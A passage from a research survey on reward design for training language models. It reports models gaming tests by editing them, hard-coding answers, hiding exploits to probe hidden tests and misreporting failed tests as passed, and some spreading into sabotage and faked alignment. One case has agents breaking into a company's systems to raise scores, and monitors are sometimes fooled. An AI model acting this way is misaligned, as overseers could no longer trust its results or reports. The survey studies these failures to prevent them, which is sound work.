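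In general, if the monitor misses a share m of cheats, the penalty must be more than 1/(1 − m) times the reward for passing for cheating to be worse than certain failure. That threshold is 1.11 times the reward if the monitor misses 10% of cheats, and twice the reward if it misses half. An employer can rarely take a rater's pay below zero, but a developer can easily give a model a negative reward. But a larger penalty also does more damage when the monitor flags an honest program. In the experiment, less accurate monitors generally left the models worse at coding.

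Leaving flagged programs out of training is weaker than penalizing them, because the model never learns to avoid them. Cheats that the monitor misses still affect the update, and they can dominate it if the monitor has removed most of the other programs.

A monitor is another measure that the model can game. In one run where the model learned to cheat, its answers grew much longer than in other runs, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. With so few runs, this could be a coincidence.

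The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which the prompt encourages exploits during training and the developer removes that encouragement afterwards. The model is meant to associate cheating with the encouragement and stop when it is removed. Some runs ended with little cheating and others with a great deal.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on tests may start to misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and faked agreement with its developers' aims. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation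 prompting.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and programming-contest problems. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but this led to wider misbehaviour only in some cases.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested another possible remedy by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct first on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and then on coding problems with flawed tests. The documents did not stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

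### Tasks with no honest solution

If the tests contradict the instructions, an honest attempt can't pass, so p is zero. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks from two coding benchmarks by either changing one expected result in the tests or adding a test that contradicted an existing one. Models were instructed to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, so any model whose program passed had broken the rules.

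When one expected test result was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, but on only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. When the tests contradicted each other, it cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench tasks. The models were tested after training, so these results don't show how they learned to cheat.

Zhong and colleagues also tried changing the instructions. The table shows cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests.

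| Change | Model and benchmark | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter instructions about flawed tests | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions about flawed tests | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The option also slightly lowered performance on the ordinary tasks, presumably because models sometimes used it on tasks they could have solved.

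In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks with five tests each, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

| Model | Cheated | Cheating attempts where the report clearly explained the conflict |
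| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts with this sentence. They added this test after the main experiment, but a fall from such high rates to zero is unlikely to be chance.

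The models' instructions conflicted, so they had to choose which to follow, and one could argue that this wasn't really cheating. The effect of the added sentence supports this argument, and so does Kimi's habit of explaining what it had done. But the argument doesn't explain why Gemini never clearly told the user about the conflict, or why GPT-5 still cheated on over half of the altered SWE-bench tasks when instructed to stop.

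A general warning seems to reduce cheating less than explicit permission to report a problem does. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57% of the final solutions as reward hacking. A prompt that stressed the need for valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

All of these instructions were given to models that had already been trained. During training with a pass/fail reward, a model that reports an impossible task gets 0, the same as for failing, while a model that cheats successfully gets 1. Training would therefore tend to undo the benefit of letting models report impossible tasks, unless correct reports were also rewarded. A developer could plant tasks known to be impossible, much like golden questions, and reward the model for reporting those but not for reporting solvable ones.

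### Hiding the tests and searching for flaws

Another approach is to lower c. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models did worse on ordinary tasks because they couldn't use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but models could still write programs that recognised the test inputs.

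In training, a developer can let the model see some tests and base the reward on others. Memorising the visible tests then doesn't help, though interfering with the checker still might. Hidden tests can also leak. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, saw GPT-5.6 Sol hide exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a search for such flaws before training. The developers removed leaked solutions from the coding tasks and restricted access to outside sources. They then repeatedly ran a "hack agent" to look for remaining weaknesses and fixed what it found, until it could no longer find a successful exploit. This precaution is sensible but can miss exploits that the model learns to find only later in training. The developers also checked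 for cheating throughout training.

### Does cheating rise with difficulty?

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest support in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave five models three puzzle games, each at five levels of difficulty, and planted a hidden solution and an exploitable bug in the files. The shortcuts were available at every level, so raising the difficulty mainly lowered p. Most models cheated more as most of the games got harder.

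Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found a similar pattern in 20 software tasks, where attempts to find an existing fix were concentrated on the harder tasks. Gui had removed the fixes, so these attempts could not succeed.

Zhong and colleagues found instead that the easier a SWE-bench task was in its original form, the more often models cheated on the impossible version. This need not contradict the prediction, because none of the altered tasks had an honest solution, so p was zero for all of them. Difficulty could then affect cheating only through c, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut may require a good understanding of the code. Similarly, the models in *Countdown-Code* cheated less on LeetCode problems than on an easier benchmark, where the cheats were easier to carry out.

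BAITBENCH included a task where the data contained nothing useful to learn, so honest work could do no better than chance. Its judges found reward hacking in only 16% of the solutions, compared with 82.5% for the task with the most. Agents often read the answers they were supposed to predict, but the judges counted this as hacking only if the final solution used them, which partly explains the low rate.

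Models often turn to cheating after trying to solve the task honestly. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Ozer and Nti told some agents that they had already failed repeatedly and been criticized for it. Among the three models in the main experiment that cheated, this raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown had no effect. This comparison was exploratory, and the planned test, which combined both kinds of pressure, was inconclusive. Roth and colleagues also found that threats made little difference.

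In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity on stories about everyday tasks going badly with its activity on stories about such tasks going well. They used the difference to measure how badly a task was going. None of the stories mentioned cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, the measure rose over the ten turns before the model cheated on an impossible coding task and fell afterwards.

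The researchers then changed this activity directly. On one task, a moderate reduction in the "going badly" activity cut the model's cheating rate from 97% to 39%. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy but kept trying honest fixes for longer. A larger reduction ended the cheating, but only because the model could no longer tell that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed.

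This suggests that Qwen's cheating depends partly on how the task seems to be going, which would make sense if repeated failure is a sign that p is low. But the result may not apply to other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the measure was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated. Even in Qwen, most of the runs without cheating reached the level at which other runs cheated.

Cheating on long tasks now makes it hard to measure what models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depends on how METR treats cheating.

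| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The model cheated in every attempt at several long tasks, so leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for those tasks. This fits the idea that cheating is most common where honest success is hardest. METR also detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

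In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to raise their scores. METR's investigation in August found that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer worked rather than on stealing the answers.

### Thresholds, weak tests and strong training

These experiments show that models learn to cheat when the tests are weak. The LeetCode experiment and *Shallow Beliefs* both trained the same model with and without flaws in the checker, which separates the effect of the flaws from that of RL in general. The amount of training matters too, since cheating became dominant in the LeetCode experiment only after 80 to 100 rounds.

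None of these studies isolates the effect of the threshold, and we know of no other study that does. Li and colleagues changed only the shape of the reward, but they measured how many problems the models solved, not how often the models cheated. In the Lua experiment by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, models printed a fixed string to collect partial credit, which shows that gaming doesn't require a threshold.

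In theory, partial credit can make cheating less attractive. Suppose an honest program has a 5% chance of passing every test and passes 60% of them on average, while a trick has a 50% chance of passing every test and otherwise passes none. Under pass/fail, the trick earns 0.5 on average and honest work earns 0.05. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the trick still earns 0.5, but honest work earns 0.6. A trick that always works earns more than honest work under both rewards, though the gap is smaller under partial credit.

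GRPO can cancel the effect of giving partial credit for passing some of the tests. Suppose 15 honest programs each pass 80% of the tests and one cheat passes them all. The cheat's reward is only 0.2 higher, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the cheat's advantage is the same as if the honest programs had earned nothing.

Partial credit can also help a model learn to cheat in small steps. A program that hard-codes the answers to 3 of 20 tests earns 0.15 under partial credit and nothing under pass/fail scoring. Pass/fail scoring could therefore protect against cheats that the model has to build up gradually, but it could also make the model more likely to learn tricks that disable all the tests at once.

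The LeetCode environment would be a good place to compare the two rewards, with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It is publicly available, and a training run takes about three hours on four high-end graphics processors.

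## Capping, bending and thresholding a learned reward score

A reward model gives each answer a number with no natural pass mark, unlike a test that a program either passes or fails. The developer can train on the raw number, cap it, bend it so that it levels off at high scores, or turn it into a threshold reward. The choice matters because a reward model's worst errors occur at the top of its range.

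### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

Measuring how far a developer can trust a reward model takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised answers against the smaller models using either RL or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. At first the gold score rose along with the smaller model's score. Later it fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, an effect known as over-optimisation.

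Two formulas fitted the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one.

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

RL: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and b shrinks as the reward model gets larger. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under RL, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

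Random error explains part of this. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Answers that score 4 points above average are, on average, only 2 points above average in true quality. The shortfall grows with the score, but quality still rises, so random error of this kind can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, such as ones so long that further length no longer helps.

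The KL penalty did not solve the problem in their experiments. It worked like stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their setup also leaves out human raters' mistakes, which would add to the problem.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

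*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one answer in a billion is worthless but scores 1,000. Moving 1% of the policy's probability to such answers adds 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If the errors were normally distributed, a one-in-a-billion error would be only about 6 standard deviations, so the same move would add about 0.06 standard deviations to the average. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, but warned that future rewards might not. A cap on the reward removes this particular danger, because no answer can then score high enough for such a small shift in probability to raise the average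 much.

More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons with a KL divergence of at most K. The gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Moving further from the starting model therefore helps up to a point, after which only more comparisons can raise the limit. To double the useful K, a developer has to roughly square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. The formula very closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. But it describes the best use of the data, and a policy trained further on the score can still do worse.

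### Bending the score with a sigmoid

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which they revised in 2026, propose two principles for reshaping a score. The reward should have limits, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their own method uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − reference score))

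The reference score is the reward model's score for the starting model's answer to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward is then the probability the reward model assigns to the new answer being preferred to the old one. The reward starts at about 0.5, where the curve is steepest.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which also trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. The table shows results after one pass through about 33,000 training examples. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The win rate is adjusted for length, and 50% would mean no improvement.

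| Reward | Rule | Win rate | Length relative to the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unshaped | The raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Standardised | Distance from the running average, in standard deviations | 0.0% | 3.5 |
| Clipped | Score kept within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | Logarithm of a sigmoid centred on a high reference score | 47.6% | 1.7 |
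| Min-max | 0 for the lowest score so far, 1 for the highest, linear between | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Sigmoid | The formula above | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Training on the unshaped score made the model write nonsense. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "sculpting celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks".

Min-max is linear, so limiting the reward without bending it already gave most of the benefit. The bend seemed to matter more in longer training. During a second pass through the data, the win rate fell under min-max but held up under the sigmoid. The log-sigmoid has a ceiling but falls without limit as the score gets worse, so it meets only half of the first principle.

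Clipping probably failed because its limits move. The running average rises as scores rise during training, and the band of rewarded scores rises with it, so training always pushes the policy toward higher scores. A fixed cap doesn't have this problem, and in separate runs, lowering a fixed cap reduced the score but improved the win rate.

### A threshold set too high

Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right. This is close to a threshold reward with a pass mark well above the starting model's usual score. The next table shows how much reward each extra point of score adds under the two curves.

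| Score above the reference | Added by the ordinary sigmoid | Added by the shifted sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| From 1 to 2 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| From 3 to 4 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

With the shifted curve, the model had a lower win rate early in training, because the early increases in reward were small, and later started hacking the reward. As for the hacking, Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preferences matched the judge's only up to a preference of about 0.8, or about 1.4 points above the reference. The shifted curve gives most of its reward beyond that level, where scores are least reliable as a measure of quality, while the ordinary sigmoid has given most of its reward by then. The shifted curve was also three times as steep, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of its position.

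### Limits of the sigmoid's advantage

The sigmoid's advantage depended on the model and the algorithm. Under PPO on a second dataset, the unshaped reward eventually drove the win rate of the larger Gemma2-9B to zero, while the sigmoid kept training stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse under either reward.

Under GRPO, the effect was smaller and mixed. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped score, while the sigmoid run ended near 62%. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped score did slightly better, at 84% compared with 81% for the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues say this is because the sigmoid mainly helps the critic, which large rewards make hard to train, and GRPO has no critic.

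GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be another reason, because it partly undoes the sigmoid's levelling off. Suppose five answers score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. Their sigmoid rewards all lie between 0.95 and 1, so the best answer earns only 0.014 more than the average. After the division, its advantage is still 0.82, compared with 1.41 for the raw score. A developer who wants high scores to stop mattering under GRPO would have to leave out the division or use a hard cap, which gives every answer above it exactly the same reward.

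Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid hardly raises the best win rate a model reaches during training. It mostly keeps the model near its best for longer, so the developer has less need to stop at exactly the right moment. This helps because checking quality throughout training takes extra evaluations. The developer can also use the levelling off of the reward as a signal to stop.

The win rates come from language models acting as judges. As a check, two of the researchers, but no outside raters, compared 200 pairs of answers from one of the sigmoid runs. One preferred the trained model's answer 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the AI judge's 68.5%.

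### When a threshold is the best reward

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that if every reward must lie between 0 and some maximum B, the best reward a developer can choose is a threshold. The proof assumes that the model then moves to the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which follows Lambert's formula. An answer earns B if its utility is above the threshold and nothing if it is below. The threshold equals the average utility of the resulting policy. This result seems to conflict with the failure of the shifted sigmoid.

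Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let the maximum reward multiply an answer's weight (its probability before rescaling) by 10.

| Reward | Multiplier for utility 0 | For utility 1 | For utility 2 | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Capped at a utility of 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.27 |
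| Linear | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1.43 |
| Accelerating (utility squared) | 1 | 1.8 | 10 | 1.49 |
| Threshold between 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.54 |

For the threshold, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 2, which add up to 2.8. The average utility is (0.3 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 2.8, or 1.54. A threshold at 1.54 rewards only the best answer, as the calculation assumed, so it meets the theorem's condition.

The reason is that probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one answer's reward takes probability away from all the others in proportion. This raises the average value of the policy's answers if that answer is better than the current average, and lowers it otherwise. Each answer should therefore earn either as much as possible or nothing. Under the linear reward, the average is 1.43, so the answer worth 1 pulls it down, yet the reward still makes that answer 3.2 times as likely relative to the worst one.

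The best threshold depends on how much the reward can change the model. If the maximum reward only doubled an answer's weight, the policy's average value could be at most 0.93. The answer worth 1 would then be above average, so it should also earn the full reward.

A threshold is best here because the range of rewards is limited, and a threshold uses the entire range to separate better-than-average answers from the rest. If the developer could raise B, a linear reward could also push the model almost entirely towards the best answer. Unlike the arguments for thresholds in human contracts, this argument doesn't involve wages or a worker's disappointment.

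### Thresholds and simple caps in practice

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by using two existing methods to steer the model as it wrote answers, without training it. In ARGS, a reward model scores ten likely next tokens (words or parts of words) at each step. In controlled decoding, a small network trained on finished answers predicts how well each continuation will score.

They softened the threshold into a sigmoid, because a hard threshold gives many different answers the same reward, and a tiny change in score can flip that reward. When B was large, making the threshold very sharp eventually worsened the results. They estimated the best threshold from ten sampled answers per prompt in controlled decoding, and from the ten candidate tokens at each step in ARGS.

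The table compares the average scores of Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from SHP, a set of Reddit-style questions. Without steering, the average was 2.95.

| Reward | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Score with a simple cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Soft threshold at the samples' average score | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Soft threshold from the theorem | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The simple cap hardly helped with ARGS and removed nearly all the benefit of controlled decoding. Wang and colleagues explain that a cap gives excellent answers the same score as acceptable ones. In the example above, a cap at a utility of 1 has the same flaw and yields only 1.27.

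These averages come from the reward model that steered the answers, so they can't rule out reward hacking. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4 to compare the thresholded answers with those from the raw score. It preferred the thresholded answers or called a tie in about 67% of cases. In three further tests, they scored the answers with a reward model that hadn't steered them. The thresholded answers still scored higher, though in one test the difference was small (−4.52 versus −4.58).

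Simple caps did better at preventing reward hacking, which is their purpose. When Wang and colleagues gave the raw score more weight in ARGS, the average score rose, but GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as the unsteered model's in less than 40% of cases. Capping the reward at 5 or 2 lowered the scores and improved GPT-4's ratings. With the cap at 2, they saw no reward hacking even at high weights.

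### Adding an answer that the reward model overrates

The theorem assumes that the score is the true utility, while Fu and colleagues study a score with flaws. The thresholds are also set at different levels. The shifted sigmoid has its midpoint 3 points above the score of a typical starting answer. The estimated threshold in Wang and colleagues' method can't be higher than the best of the ten samples, so it stays among scores that the starting model already reaches.

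Both differences show up if we add a fourth answer to the example, a string of impressive but meaningless phrases. Its utility is 0, but the reward model scores it 6. It starts with a probability of 0.01, taken from the other worthless answer, so the untrained model still delivers 0.70. The other answers are scored correctly.

| Reward | Share of the overrated answer | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
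| Linear without a limit | 74% | 0.37 |
| Linear, rescaled so that a score of 6 earns the maximum | 7% | 0.89 |
| Linear, capped at a score of 2 | 3% | 1.40 |
| Threshold between 1 and 2 | 3% | 1.49 |
| Threshold between 2 and 6 | 9% | 0.64 |

Without a limit, the overrated answer comes to dominate, because each extra point of score multiplies its weight by 3.2. A limit stops any answer from becoming more than ten times as likely as before, so an answer that starts at 1% stays at or below 10%. Rescaling the linear reward, as min-max does, keeps it within the limit but uses most of the range on the gap between 2 and 6, which leaves little difference in reward between the good answers.

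The low threshold still does best, even though the score is wrong. It gives the overrated answer and the best honest answer the same reward, so they keep their original ratio of 1 to 20. The high threshold rewards only the overrated answer and leaves the user worse off than no training. Max@k training could have the same problem, since it also favours the highest scores.

A developer who knows only the scores may choose the high threshold by following the theorem. With a multiplier of 10, the policy's average score is 1.70, so the calculated threshold correctly falls between 1 and 2. But the overrated answer inflates that average, and does so more as the multiplier rises. At a multiplier of 30, the threshold is 1.99 and the policy's true utility is 1.73. At 35, the threshold is 2.09, just above the score of the best honest answer. Only the overrated answer then earns a reward, and true utility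 drops to 0.52.

Wang and colleagues tested their method with an unreliable score by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the results hardly changed. But such noise almost never produces an error of 6 points and, unlike a real flaw in a reward model, it doesn't favour the same bad answer every time.

To guard against such flaws, a developer could have people rate a sample of answers at each score level and find where the scores stop tracking quality. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, which used an AI judge instead of people, this happened about 1.4 points above the reference. A threshold or cap below that point would ignore some real differences in quality between the best answers, but it would not give extra reward for scores the developer has no reason to trust.

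## Guessing when only correct answers are paid

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, while an error and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has the higher average reward whenever p is above zero.

RL fine-tuning with a pass/fail reward works the same way. If 16 sampled answers include 4 correct ones, 10 wrong ones and 2 that say "I don't know", the average reward is 0.25. Each "I don't know" scores 0.25 below that average, as does each wrong answer, so the update makes both less likely. The model learns nothing from a group with no correct answers, so the pressure to guess comes from questions where guesses sometimes succeed. However, the model may carry the habit over to questions where they never do.

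### Exams that give no credit for a blank

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

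Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers compare models and methods by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column shows what each model would score if it lost a point for every error.

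| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini left 1.5% of the questions unanswered and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its error rate also rose, to 76.7%, or roughly ten additional errors for each additional correct answer.

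### Other explanations

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes grading alongside two other proposed causes. One is that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input, which Xu and colleagues proved in 2024. The other is that training on human preferences rewards what raters like, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucinations, and that grading adds to them. Reward models make this worse because they learn from raters who often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. If so, changing the benchmarks would not fix the whole problem.

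OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. This conflicts with Xu's result less than it seems, because Xu counts any failure to match the ground truth as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid answer, even to a question that no computer could solve in a reasonable time, because a model that abstains hasn't stated a falsehood.

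### Setting a confidence target

To make abstaining worthwhile, a designer can charge for errors. If an error costs L and "I don't know" earns 0, answering with confidence p earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make the model answer only when its confidence exceeds some target t, the designer sets

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2, which would imply a confidence target of two-thirds. With a penalty of 3, answering at 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. At 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

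The designer can get the same effect without negative scores by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error. The two versions are equivalent under GRPO, because subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling.

A high target could cause trouble early in training. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, a model that is right 20% of the time loses 2.2 points per attempt on average. Training might therefore teach it to decline every question, leaving it few correct answers to learn from.

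Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state the scoring rule in each question. They tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. The table gives average SimpleQA scores without and with this safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score when the prompt implies an error penalty of 1 |
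| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy but raises its score when the penalty applies. The safeguard would also have raised scores under an unstated penalty of 1, but telling the models about the penalty changed what they did. Without the safeguard, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt left out the scoring rule and 0.18 when the prompt included it. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

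The experiment shows that grading can change which version of a system looks best, but not that models developed under such grading would hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target, so a model that follows stated targets may still misjudge when to abstain in ordinary use.

### Paying for honest confidence

Instead of choosing one target, a designer can ask the model how sure it is and reward an accurate reply. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

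correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a stated confidence of 80%, a right answer earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns most by stating its true confidence. It then earns p², which rises with p, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. The squared gap is called the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest probabilities get the best average score.

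When a model reports its confidence honestly, its reward accelerates as p rises. A model that is 90% sure of one answer and 50% sure of another earns 1.06 in total, compared with 0.98 if it is 70% sure of both. The reward therefore favours a model that can tell which of its answers are reliable.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and, separately, with a pass/fail reward. They did this once on HotpotQA and once on maths problems. HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages, and they removed some of the relevant passages to create uncertainty. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, here in percentage points. Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error.

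| Training | Tasks like those in training | Other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA: before RL | 39.7% / 53 | 53.3% / 40 |
| HotpotQA: pass/fail | 63.0% / 37 | 53.9% / 46 |
| HotpotQA: confidence reward | 62.1% / 3 | 56.2% / 21 |
| Maths: before RL | 56.1% / 39 | 47.8% / 45 |
| Maths: pass/fail | 72.9% / 26 | 52.5% / 49 |
| Maths: confidence reward | 72.7% / 10 | 50.9% / 25 |
| Maths: warm-up, then confidence reward | 72.2% / 8 | 43.8% / 18 |

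The confidence reward lowered accuracy by less than a point on familiar tasks and greatly improved calibration. On other tasks, pass/fail training made calibration worse than before RL, while the confidence reward roughly halved the calibration error. The remaining error, more than 20 points, is still large.

The warm-up in the last row was a short round of training on 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty. It gave the best calibration on maths but lowered accuracy on other tasks below its level before training. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of what it had learned earlier.

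The pass/fail models had no practice in stating confidence, which probably explains part of the gap. Asking the HotpotQA pass/fail model to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its calibration error only from 37 to 34. Training a second model to judge its answers lowered the error to 7, close to the result with the confidence reward, though this requires running two models. On maths, given one right and one wrong answer, the second model would rate the right one higher 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the model trained with the confidence reward but without the warm-up.

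Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful answers. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always outputs 0% confidence has no calibration error.

### When a deliberate error pays

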